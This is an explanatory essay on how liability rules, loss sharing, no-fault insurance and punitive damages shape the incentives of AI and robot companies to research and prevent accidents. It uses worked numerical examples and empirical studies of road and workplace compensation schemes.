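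Hindsight can raise the company's expected share above what the law sets. Suppose the law sets σ at 0.3, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the court will wrongly decide, in hindsight, that the company should have known about the flaw and make it pay everything. The risk of this mistake raises the company's expected share to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, just enough to make the simulations worthwhile.

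Judging a company's precautions by what a court knows later is an unreliable way to encourage research. Guido Calabresi and Alvin Klevorick argue, according to Faure and colleagues, that companies uncertain about what the court will know may take either too much care or too little. Extra precautions might let a company escape liability altogether, which can be worth more to the company than preventing the accidents is worth to society. But a company that expects later evidence to show its activity was safer than everyone thought could skip a precaution and hope the court agrees.

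Faure and colleagues conclude that neither judging by the knowledge available at the time nor judging by later knowledge is always better. The first can lead to too little research, and the second can lead to too much.

### Keeping bad findings quiet

Shavell assumes that a company that finds a danger will have to take more care. Ben-Shahar points out that it might keep the finding secret instead. A company that can do this has no reason to avoid learning about dangers, but what it learns may not help anyone. At σ = 0.2, the robot company could learn about the flaw, decline to spend $4 million fixing it, and pay $2 million for the accidents as if it had never known.

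Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, models a manufacturer that begins to suspect a product already on sale is dangerous. The manufacturer can pay for a study, recall the product, or keep selling it. A recall prevents future injuries, but it also alerts people who have already been hurt and might otherwise have blamed something else. Ben-Shahar finds that heavier liability can therefore lead to fewer and later recalls, and to less research into whether one is needed.

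A recall can prompt thousands of lawsuits. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, although the label already warned of the risk. Within a year of the recall, there were almost 15,000 lawsuits. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, while evidence of heart problems accumulated, and thousands of lawsuits followed that recall too. Neither case shows that the company delayed its recall to avoid lawsuits.

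Loss sharing can help here. Suppose the robot company discovers that a flaw has already injured people who think they just tripped. A recall would cost $0.5 million and prevent $2 million of future injuries, but announcing it would prompt $3 million of claims for past injuries. Under strict liability, the company would pay $3.5 million if it announced the recall and $2 million if it stayed silent, so it stays silent.

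Under a loss-sharing rule, the company owes only a share σ of the past injuries, because it was not at fault when they happened. If it stays silent, it must pay in full for the future injuries, because it knew about the flaw before they happened. A recall costs 0.5 + 3σ million dollars, which is less than the $2 million for the future injuries if σ is below 0.5. A high share therefore encourages the company to look for dangers but discourages it from disclosing them. Sharing can encourage a recall only if courts can establish what the engineers knew. Ben-Shahar assumes that they cannot, in which case the company would pay only 2σ million dollars for the future injuries and would stay silent at any share.

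Ben-Shahar recommends limiting liability after a recall, partly by changing the rules of evidence, but admits that courts would struggle to calculate the ideal reduction. The problem may take a different form in software, because a robot company can fix its whole fleet overnight with an update that attracts no attention. Future pedestrians would be safer, but the people already injured would not find out why they were hurt, and other companies might leave the same flaw in place.

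### Do AI companies avoid finding out?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents the optimistic view that liability gives AI companies a direct financial reason to identify and test for dangers before release. Shavell's model predicts this under strict liability. Under negligence, a company also has to consider how its research will look in court.

*Operational Agency* points out that internal safety reports and risk analyses can be used to prove what a company knew. Gregory Ulmer, James Phillips and Ryan Walton, of the American law firm BakerHostetler, describe a typical case in their chapter of the guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026*. The injured person's lawyers obtain test data, records of design discussions and early drafts of safety warnings. At trial they tell a simple story in which the company knew people would trust its system and chose to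 release it quickly anyway. A company that had tested less would have fewer documents to hand over.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds evidence that this already affects cyber insurance. After an attack, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper predicts the same for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about estimating AI risks, records a similar worry that companies may suppress information unless the law protects them when they disclose it. Both papers offer informed predictions about AI companies rather than observations of how they behave.

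*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' research increasingly focused on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4 per cent of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, including medical and financial applications, persuasion and false statements. The researchers argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down such problems.

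Only 6 per cent of academic papers covered these subjects, even though universities do not sell AI systems, which makes liability a less likely explanation for the companies' low figure. Universities lack access to the companies' usage records, which might explain the universities' low figure but not the companies'. Publications are also a poor measure of research, since a company may study a danger thoroughly and tell nobody. The figures are equally consistent with concealment, commercial secrecy and lack of interest.

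Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to data on AI systems in use, and think this will probably require a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that provide the access. If the protection only prevents lawyers from using a company's findings against it, the company can look for dangers without fearing that its findings will be used in court, but it can also find a flaw and leave it in place. If the protection excuses the company from paying for the harm, σ falls to 0 and the company has even less reason to make repairs. A safe harbour that applied only if the company reported the danger and corrected it within a set time would avoid both problems. But the company would still have to pay for the correction, so if its share of the loss is low, it might still prefer not to look.

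### Useful products that companies are afraid to sell

Faure and colleagues describe a disagreement over how liability for unknown risks affects innovation. William Landes and Richard Posner argue that it encourages manufacturers to develop safer technology instead of waiting for information to emerge. Peter Huber argues that manufacturers will withhold new products that might have unknown dangers. They may even keep selling an older, more dangerous product because they understand its risks and can plan for them.

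A company is most likely to withdraw a useful product when other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a delivery service is worth $3 million a year, of which customers get $2 million and the company earns $1 million. Unforeseeable accidents are expected to cost $1.5 million a year. The service is worth more than the accidents cost, but under strict liability the company loses $0.5 million a year and closes it, unless it can raise its prices. If the company bears only half the accident costs, it earns $0.25 million a year and keeps the service open.

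The same leniency can keep a service open when it ought to close. If the accidents cost $4 million a year, the service does more harm than good. Strict liability would end it, but a company that pays only a 0.2 share of the losses would still earn $0.2 million and keep it going. When the dangers are unknown, lawmakers cannot tell whether a service is worth keeping. Faure and colleagues advise more caution about liability for products that serve an important social purpose, such as a new cancer drug.

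They also suggest that the state could sometimes bear the loss. American manufacturers agreed to sell a swine flu vaccine only after the federal government accepted that it would be the sole defendant in any lawsuit over side effects. That kept the vaccine available and gave injured people somebody to sue. It also meant that the manufacturers would not pay injured people for unforeseen side effects, so liability to those people no longer gave the companies a reason to look for such effects.

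## What changes when makers, operators and users of an AI system share the loss?

In the robot case, one company built the robot, wrote its software and ran it. More often, several businesses divide that work. A developer trains a vision model, a maker builds a robot around it, a delivery service operates the robot, and a shopper uses the service. Each has a contract with the next, so they can adjust their prices to reflect who will pay for accidents. The woman on the pavement cannot do this because she has no contract with any of them.

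### How prices can undo a split

Suppose each robot causes an expected accident loss of $100 a year. The law puts $40 of this on the maker and $30 on the delivery service that leases the robot, and leaves $30 with pedestrians. Before accident costs, a year's use of the robot is worth $1,000 to the service. If the service knows the risk, it will pay at most $970. If the maker charges that much, it keeps $930 after paying its $40 for accidents. If the law moved the service's $30 to the maker, the maker could charge $1,000 but would pay $70 for accidents, so it would still keep $930 and effectively bears $70 under both rules.

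The maker's safety decisions are also the same. Suppose a sensor costs $30 a year and halves the accident loss. It cuts the maker's own liability by $20, and the service will pay $15 more for the robot because its expected loss falls from $30 to $15. The maker fits the sensor because it gains $35 for a cost of $30. It would not fit a sensor that cost $40, although that sensor would still save society $50, because nobody pays the maker for the $15 that pedestrians save. The maker's decision depends on how much of the loss falls on the maker and the service together. If many makers compete, the service pays most of the $70 through the price, but makers still fit the $30 sensor because it lowers the total cost of using their robots.

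This doesn't work if the service is unaware of the danger, because it will pay $1,000 with or without the sensor. The sensor then saves the maker only $20, so the maker leaves it out. If the law had put the full $70 on the maker, the sensor would have saved it $35. The split between businesses therefore matters most for risks that buyers cannot price, which include nearly all unforeseeable ones. If the maker can't estimate the danger either, it won't buy the sensor under any split.

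Contracts can also undo a rule that puts the loss on the maker. The maker could ask the service to reimburse it for whatever it pays injured pedestrians. A service that understood the risk would demand a discount, but one that didn't might agree without one, leaving the maker with no reason to buy the sensor.

### Model developers and their customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates its own fee, decides how much training to add, and competes for customers. In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The supplier still has a reason to invest in safety, because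 agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees to compensate, and everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same.

The supplier may spend too little however the law splits the liability. Suppose extra training costs $6 million and would save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the supplier can collect half of those savings in fees, it recovers only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each bargains alone, after the supplier has decided. Tsoy finds that the supplier spends more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage fees make agencies use the model less.

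Adding new liability, rather than dividing existing liability, can raise or lower spending on safety. More liability for accidents that training can prevent makes training more worthwhile. But liability for accidents that no amount of training would prevent makes the service more expensive, so agencies sell less of it and each dollar of training protects fewer transactions. If most of the new liability is for these unpreventable accidents, safety spending falls.

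A regulator could require a minimum level of safety instead. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one supplier and one customer, a weak requirement could make the final product less safe. Tsoy does not find this effect, though a very strict requirement could drive the supplier out of the market.

These results apply to familiar errors, such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy. Tsoy assumes that accidents decline along a known curve as training data grows, so all the businesses can work out what safety is worth and bargain over it. The model excludes catastrophes, and it would not cover the robot's swerve either, because nobody could have estimated that danger in advance.

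### Users who trust the system too much

Users may misjudge even a well-known risk. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, consider software that advises a person who makes the final decision. A doctor might use it to predict whether a patient has cancer, but she must then work out whether treatment would help. Courts cannot observe how much thought she gives this question, so they can't require careful thought as part of due care.

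If the doctor knows how accurate the software is, the best rule is for her to bear the whole loss. She then thinks carefully, and the maker invests the right amount in accuracy because she is willing to pay for it. Moving part of the loss to the maker would only give the doctor less reason to think carefully.

If she overrates the software, she thinks too little even with full liability, and the maker may invest the wrong amount. Suppose an improvement raises accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, but she believes it goes from 97 to 98. She will pay for one percentage point when she gets five, so the maker invests too little. If she instead believes it goes from 92 to 99 per cent, she overpays and the maker invests too much.

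Having the maker bear part of the loss can help because what it pays for accidents then depends on how accurate the software really is. If the maker was investing too much, sharing the loss brings its spending down towards the right level. If it was investing too little, the effect is unclear, because better software also leads the doctor to check less, and the maker now pays for some of the resulting mistakes. Obidzinski and Oytana give a condition under which sharing is better than full user liability, but they don't give a general figure for the best share.

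A companion model covers systems that work alone until they need a human to take over, such as a partly self-driving car. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume that the less often people have to step in, the less attention they pay and the more harm they do when they finally act. Their example uses these figures, with each intervention also costing the user 40 in effort:

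| | No AI | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the user must step in | Always | 60% | 20% |
| Expected harm per intervention | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Development cost | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Total social cost | 50 | 41 | 39 |

High autonomy is best for society. But a quarter of users don't realise they will stop paying attention. They care only about the effort they save, so they will pay up to 16 for the basic system and 32 for the better one. If users bear all the harm, the maker does best by selling everyone the basic system. If the maker bears all the harm and sells to everyone, it loses 1 on the basic system and earns 1 on the better one, so it builds the better one.

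But the maker may not want to sell to everyone. Users who know their own weakness will pay 42 for the better system when the maker covers the harm. At that price, the maker loses the other quarter of its customers but earns 2 instead of 1. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that lawmakers face a trade-off between better systems and wider use.

Their figures allow a worse outcome, which the example does not mention. The maker could sell the basic system for 26 to the users who know their weakness, and earn 5.5. That is its best option under full liability, so it would build the inferior system and exclude a quarter of users. The social cost would be 44.5, compared with 41 when users bear the harm. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that putting the whole loss on the maker can make things worse if the maker responds by changing its price.

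In the general model, if only users who know their weakness buy the system, its price adjusts to how the loss is split, so the split doesn't affect the system's design. If everyone buys the system, the maker designs the best one only when the maker bears the whole loss.

### Leaving the remaining loss with the robot maker

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule for robots that a human operator partly controls. A careless operator, such as one who ignores an alert, pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays for everything, whether or not the robot was defective. The rule explicitly covers a robot that behaves in a way nobody wanted in a new situation, so the manufacturer would owe the woman her full $100,000.

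They choose the maker to bear the loss because courts cannot tell how much research it should have done. In their model, doubling research spending halves the expected loss. For example, a maker that spends r million dollars on research might face an expected loss of 100/r million. The total cost to society, r + 100/r, is lowest when r is 10. A maker that bears the whole loss minimises the same sum, so it spends $10 million.

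By the same formula, the maker would spend 10√σ million if it bore only a share σ of the loss and buyers could not price the rest.

| Maker's share σ | Research ($ million) | Expected accident loss ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Cutting the maker's share in half reduces its research by 29 per cent and raises the total cost by only 6 per cent. The effect is milder than in the earlier example, where the company either did or skipped a single $0.3 million research project. This calculation probably fits companies that can choose among many small projects better than the earlier one does. Both calculations assume that the maker can estimate how much further research would save.

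Under the proposal, careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues would correct this with a usage fee. A robot can record how far it travels or how many operations it performs, and the maker can charge for each mile or operation the accident cost it adds. Guerra and colleagues doubt that prices would work as well if operators bore the remaining loss instead. Operators would then have to pay more for safer robots, but they can't tell how safe a robot is when they buy it.

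The pedestrian pays no fee, so she might still walk among the robots too often. Guerra and colleagues accept this because they consider it less important than the maker's research, which seems right when the pedestrian is just walking home.

The maker would also want to install recorders, since it avoids paying if it proves that the operator was careless. The recordings would help courts, though the maker would have a reason to design logs that show operators' mistakes more clearly than its own. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no country has tried the rule, so its effects are theoretical. In *Liability or no liability?*, Parisi has since extended the idea to other third parties.

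### Paying the state instead of the victim

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that holding manufacturers strictly liable would have almost no effect on collisions between two self-driving cars. Strict manufacturer liability is the obvious alternative to driver liability once cars drive themselves, because careless drivers no longer cause accidents.

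Suppose cars belonging to Ann and Bob collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. With no liability, each owner bears $25,000. Under strict liability, Ann's manufacturer pays Bob $25,000 and recovers the money from Ann through a fee for each mile she travels. Bob's manufacturer likewise pays Ann $25,000 and recovers it from Bob. An accident therefore still costs each owner $25,000, now through the mileage fee.

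This affects which car Ann buys. Suppose a safer car costs her $1,000 more and reduces the expected number of accidents by 0.025. At $50,000 per accident, society saves $1,250, so the safer car is worth buying. Ann saves only $625, with or without strict liability, so she buys the cheaper one. She also drives too much. If another 1,000 miles add 0.015 expected accidents, they cost society $750 but her only $375.

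Shavell's solution is decoupling, in which each manufacturer pays the $25,000 to the state. Ann then bears her own loss and pays a mileage fee that covers Bob's. An accident costs her the full $50,000, so she buys the safer car and takes only the trips that are worth their full cost. Bob faces the same costs, so together they bear $100,000 for a $50,000 accident. Shavell explains that this is not excessive if they are strangers who decide separately. A taxi company that owned both cars, however, would already bear the whole $50,000 without any liability, and paying the state another $50,000 would make it too cautious. The rule would therefore need an exception for collisions within one fleet.

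Shavell's argument that strict liability changes nothing depends on both sides causing and suffering similar harm, so it does not apply to the woman on the pavement. If the robot's maker has to pay her $100,000, no matching payment comes back to the robot's owner, so strict liability gives the maker and the owner a strong reason to prevent the accident. Paying the $100,000 to the state instead would only add a reason for her to walk less.

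The usual objection to decoupling is that victims who get nothing won't sue. That objection is weaker here because a car could automatically report its collisions. Guerra and colleagues also object that victims should receive the money, and this objection remains serious unless victims are compensated some other way.

Buyers must also understand how safe each car is. Shavell assumes they do, perhaps because independent organisations test the cars. If nobody knows that a pattern of road markings confuses one model, its price won't reflect the danger, although its manufacturer will pay the state more once accidents begin.

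### Is the manufacturer the cheapest cost avoider?

Calabresi's principle that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply has also shaped a proposal for humanoid robots in China. A household user can give a robot instructions and switch it off, but can't control every movement or work out why it knocked over a child. An owner who isn't using the robot can do even less, and owners who had to bear every loss might buy simpler machines. The manufacturer has the technical records, can change the software on every robot, and can leave out an algorithm that seems too unpredictable.

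This is a good argument for putting the loss on the manufacturer rather than the user or the owner. It is less clear who counts as the manufacturer, because one company may assemble the robot around a model that another company trained. The assembler can limit the robot's strength and speed but may be unable to retrain the model. If both companies understand a danger, their contract can give the model's developer a reason to reduce it. They can't bargain over a failure that neither has imagined, so a rule that puts the whole loss on the assembler may encourage limits on the robot more than research into the model.

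The proposal would create a safe harbour for manufacturers rather than hold them strictly liable, because of the common worry that strict liability would discourage development. Software would not count as having malfunctioned if a reasonable person controlling the robot could not have avoided the accident either. Regulators would build this test into technical standards, and a manufacturer that met the safety and transparency standards could have a full or partial defence.

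These two tests could lead to opposite results in the delivery robot case. Under the human comparison, as under the Rhode Island bill, the company would pay $100,000. But the company met every applicable standard, so if compliance were a full defence, she would get nothing.

A full compliance defence also conflicts with the reason for making the manufacturer bear the loss, because it moves the loss from the party that can do most about an unexpected failure to the injured person, who can do least. The human comparison is better in this respect, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to prevent accidents that only a machine could avoid, such as by reacting faster than any person. A partial defence that reduced the manufacturer's share to, say, 0.3 would preserve some of its incentive to do more than either test requires.

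The proposal also calls for devices, similar to flight recorders, that log the user's commands and the software's actions, and for independent testing after accidents. Both would be useful under any of the rules, because someone has to establish whether the user or the software was in control.

### When a company cannot pay

All of these rules are less effective if the company that owes the money doesn't have it. Suppose a failure would cause $10 million of harm and a start-up has only $2 million. The start-up pays the smaller of its share of the loss and its total assets, so it would lose $2 million whether σ is 0.2 or 1. If the failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the start-up's expected loss is $200,000, although the expected harm is $1 million. The start-up would therefore lose money by spending $300,000 on a precaution that prevents the failure, even though society would benefit.

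A longer chain of businesses can help, because someone else in it may be able to pay. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier's 2005 model covers products with which consumers injure other people. As Obidzinski and Oytana summarise it, a consumer who can pay bears the full loss, but if the consumer can't, it may be best for the manufacturer to cover the shortfall. If a delivery service with $2 million caused the $10 million of harm, the robot's maker would owe the other $8 million, which would give it a reason to care how safely its customers could use its robots. Under Guerra and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the manufacturer pays when the operator was careful, however rich the operator is.

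This solution fails if nobody in the chain can pay, or if a large company puts its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. It also fails for the largest disasters that people fear from advanced AI. No developer could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and no lawsuit could follow a disaster that killed everyone.

### Charging for catastrophes in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for a court to make anyone pay for it. Ordinary damages can't deter a company from taking such a risk, so Weil proposes that courts charge the company before the disaster happens. If a weakness in a system that could cause the disaster first causes a smaller accident, courts would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's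 actual loss, to reflect the disaster that might have happened instead.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company expects the weakness behind that risk to cause five smaller accidents, a court could add $200 million to the damages for each one. The company would then expect to pay $1 billion for the catastrophic risk and would have a reason to reduce it. It would also pay far more than the full loss from each smaller accident.

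The calculation works only if the smaller accidents and the catastrophe share a cause. Otherwise the company could prevent the small accidents with a cheap patch and leave the larger danger in place. Weil would therefore increase the award when precautions against the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He would also treat developing the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, and require them to carry liability insurance.

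American law is one obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would apply them to companies that were neither. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $200 million award for a smaller accident that did $1 million of harm would be 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement but not these constitutional limits. Supporters can reply that the award makes a company pay for a risk it created and does not punish it for injuring strangers, but no court has had to decide whether that distinction makes such an award constitutional.

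Someone would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert witness says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in 10 million, the award in the example would be $200 million under the first estimate and $200,000 under the second. Weil's supporters can fairly answer that leaving the risk out amounts to estimating its probability at zero, which is probably less accurate. A regulator deciding whether to license the system would face the same uncertainty, but it could act before anyone was hurt.

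The company's limited assets become a problem again if warnings are rare. If it expects only a 10 per cent chance of one smaller accident, the award has to be $10 billion to reflect the same $1 billion risk, and a company worth $2 billion could not pay it. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, there is no earlier case in which to charge the company. Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide small accidents or settle them quietly, and those accidents are the best evidence that something worse was possible.

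## What happened to safety where losses were paid without fault?

No country has shared the losses from AI accidents for long enough to show how doing so affects safety. But governments have for decades compensated victims of road and workplace accidents through no-fault schemes, which pay people regardless of who was careless. Economists have argued since at least 1982 about whether these schemes led to more deaths.

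### Do people drive worse when nobody can sue them?

Massachusetts started the first American no-fault scheme for drivers in 1971, and fifteen more states had one by 1975. After a crash, each driver's own insurer pays that driver's medical bills and lost wages, whoever caused it. In return, people lose the right to sue over less serious injuries. Some states set the threshold for suing as a sum of money, and others describe the injuries that qualify.

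Suppose a man runs a red light and injures another driver, who needs $1,000 of treatment. Under negligence he or his insurer owes the $1,000, but under no-fault the injured driver's insurer pays. A loss-sharing rule would still make the man owe everything because he was careless, whereas no-fault insurance removes that liability for minor injuries. So if no-fault leads to more deaths, it doesn't follow that loss sharing would.

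Researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance laws increase road deaths. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) describes the early studies. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased road deaths. Four years later, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her calculations with more years of data and found the opposite, and other researchers found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia thought these studies had confused the effect of no-fault with that of compulsory insurance, because most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time. Using data for 1970 to 1998, they compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary liability.

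They estimate that no-fault increased deaths by about 6 per cent, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths also rose more in states that made it harder to sue. But when they compared only the few years around each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is reasonable. However, a comparison over nearly thirty years gives no-fault states more time to diverge from the others for unrelated reasons.

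David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss tried to control for the reasons states adopted no-fault insurance, and found death rates 5.5 to 9.9 per cent higher under no-fault, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. But *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) found no significant effect on fatal accidents or driver care. Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no effect on accidents either.

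These negative results deserve to be taken seriously because, even in American no-fault states, the family of someone killed in a crash can normally still sue. The laws reduced drivers' liability for minor injuries but not for deaths. They could therefore increase deaths only by making people drive less carefully in general, which should also have made minor crashes more common.

Deaths may also be a poor measure of how people drive. Northwestern University's *Crash victims 70% less likely to be transferred between hospitals* (2026) reports on badly injured crash victims covered by Medicare, America's public health insurance mainly for older people. Hospitals transferred 2.3 per cent of these patients in Florida and New York, which have no-fault laws, compared with 8.1 per cent in Maryland and Wisconsin, which don't. The researchers found no such difference for people severely injured in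 falls, whose treatment car insurers do not pay for.

So no-fault laws may affect where victims receive treatment. If patients who need a specialist trauma centre are less likely to reach one, deaths could rise even if everybody drove as before. We can't determine from data on older patients in four states how much of the earlier 6 per cent this explains, if any.

Canada is a stricter test, because people in Quebec and Manitoba cannot sue over their injuries at all. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, compared four no-fault provinces with three that kept liability and found about 5 per cent more fatal accidents under no-fault. The increase was 6.29 per cent in Quebec and Manitoba and 4.11 per cent in Saskatchewan, where people could sue for losses above a certain sum. It was not significant in Ontario, where people could sue if their injuries were serious enough.

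That is roughly the pattern to expect if the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful. But the evidence comes from only four provinces, and they made other changes too. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2009) reports that Quebec introduced penalty points for driving licences together with no-fault in 1978, and that its road death rate halved over the next fifteen years. Road deaths were falling in most rich countries, so researchers have to estimate how far they would have fallen without no-fault.

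The most reasonable reading is that abolishing injury lawsuits probably costs some lives, while the partial American schemes may not have.

### Charging bad drivers more

In Quebec, a public monopoly insures everyone against injury, and until 1992 its premiums did not depend on how people drove. From 1 December that year, without changing what victims received, it based each driver's premium, due every two years, on the points they had collected for traffic offences since their last payment.

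Pinquet and colleagues followed about 40,000 licence holders from 1983 to 1996, adding new drivers each year. The insurer recorded 17.6 offences a year per hundred drivers before it changed its prices and 15.4 afterwards. In a fuller analysis, they estimate that the new prices reduced offences by 15 per cent.

There was no comparison group, because the same insurer covered everybody. Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile*, found that both offences and accidents fell. Police officers may have given more warnings and fewer tickets once they knew a ticket would raise someone's premium, but that would not explain the fall in accidents.

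Quebec did not restore the right to sue, so its experience shows that a scheme can pay victims regardless of fault and still charge careless people more. Basing the charges on offences instead of injuries helped, because most bad drivers would have gone years without an injury on their record. In an average year, there were 16.9 recorded offences per hundred drivers but only 1.4 accidents that injured anyone. Dionne and Vanasse found that a driver's points for offences over two years were a good predictor of accidents over the next two.

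Drivers also had an incentive besides money. Those who collected enough points lost their licences, and Pinquet and colleagues found that people drove more carefully as they approached that limit. The equivalent for a robot company would be losing its permit to operate in a city.

### Coal mines and factories

Workers' compensation resembles a loss-sharing rule more closely. In the early twentieth century, injured American workers usually had to prove that their employer was negligent. Even then, they could lose if they had been careless themselves, had accepted the risk, or a fellow worker had caused the accident. In the 1910s, most states replaced this system with one that required employers to pay medical costs and part of the lost wages, often about two thirds, regardless of fault. Workers bore the rest of their lost wages and all of the pain. The injurer's share, σ, therefore rose from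 0 to well below 1. However, careless employers benefited from the change because workers could no longer sue them for the full loss.

Price Fishback (1987) found that death rates in early twentieth-century coal mining rose after states replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989), however, used data from the early 1980s to estimate that workplace death rates would have been at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation.

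One explanation is the way insurers set premiums. If an employer pays the average rate for its industry, almost all the savings from a safer workplace go to its competitors. Under experience rating, an insurer adjusts the premium to the employer's own accident record, so the employer keeps more of the savings. Modern insurers do this extensively for large employers but much less for small ones, whose records contain too few accidents to be a reliable guide to risk. Consistent with this explanation, John Ruser (1985) found that when states made benefits more generous, recorded injuries rose, but they rose less in large firms, which had more to lose from a bad record.

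But experience rating cannot be the whole explanation. James Chelius (1976) studied roughly the same decades as Fishback and found that machinery deaths fell when workers' compensation replaced negligence. The difference may lie in who controlled the danger. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms that a foreman seldom visited, and they were paid by the ton, so time spent propping up the roof cost them wages. Mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay for injuries than to supervise everyone, while compensation gave miners a little less to lose from taking risks.

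Moore and Viscusi compared places with more and less generous benefits and extrapolated to a country with no benefits, which nobody had observed. That is a weakness in their estimate, but they were right to count deaths. Generous benefits can encourage workers to report injuries they would otherwise have ignored, whereas employers can't easily overlook a death.

A robot on a pavement is more like the factory machine than the mine, because the company controls the robot's speed and software and the pedestrian can do little to prevent an accident. A software agent that employees use however they like, out of its developer's sight, may be more like the mine.

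### What did liability do to new products?

Insurance against road and workplace accidents mostly affects how carefully people do familiar things. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied how liability affects innovation, and their examples are closer to AI.

In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants with a coating that contained Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but it spent tens of millions of dollars defending a material that had earned it a few cents per implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

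In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials used in implants did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the market for those materials. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of these materials from most product liability lawsuits over implants.

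A company that sells a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to DuPont. If a maker of hospital software pays the company $5,000 a year but could expose it to a $50 million lawsuit, the company may refuse to serve hospitals. Unlike DuPont, though, the company designed the model that makes the decisions and can often improve it, so protecting it from liability would sacrifice more safety than protecting DuPont would. Patent counts also don't show whether the missing implants would have been good ones.

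*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) shows a danger encouraging innovation in radiation devices. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that a CT scanner had given about 200 patients far too much radiation, and newspapers found similar accidents elsewhere. The paper finds that manufacturers of radiation devices then patented more ways to reduce or control radiation and brought more new products to market than makers of comparable devices did.

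No law had changed, so this is evidence about how customers react to fear more than about liability. Hospitals already knew that radiation was dangerous, but the news made them willing to pay for protection. That suggests publicity about accidents can push companies to invest in controlling a danger if their buyers care about it. This pressure may be weaker when the person at risk is not the buyer, as with the woman on the pavement and the robot.

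Galasso and Luo also found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that patents for medical devices fell in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. This is consistent with the implant study, because liability can create a market for safety products when it falls on the customer but destroy a market when it falls on a supplier that earns too little to accept the risk.

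In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) argue that lower liability gives companies less reason to prevent accidents but can also make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. They compared accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents, across American states between 1981 and 2000. Several limits on liability, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, were associated with fewer deaths, although one type of reform was associated with more. States pass such laws in packages and for political reasons, so it is hard to separate the effect of each law.

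### Familiar accidents and surprises

Most of this evidence concerns dangers that were already known, such as running a red light or a mine roof collapsing. The studies therefore test whether people still take familiar precautions when somebody else pays part of the loss. They provide much less evidence about whether a company will search for a failure that nobody has imagined.

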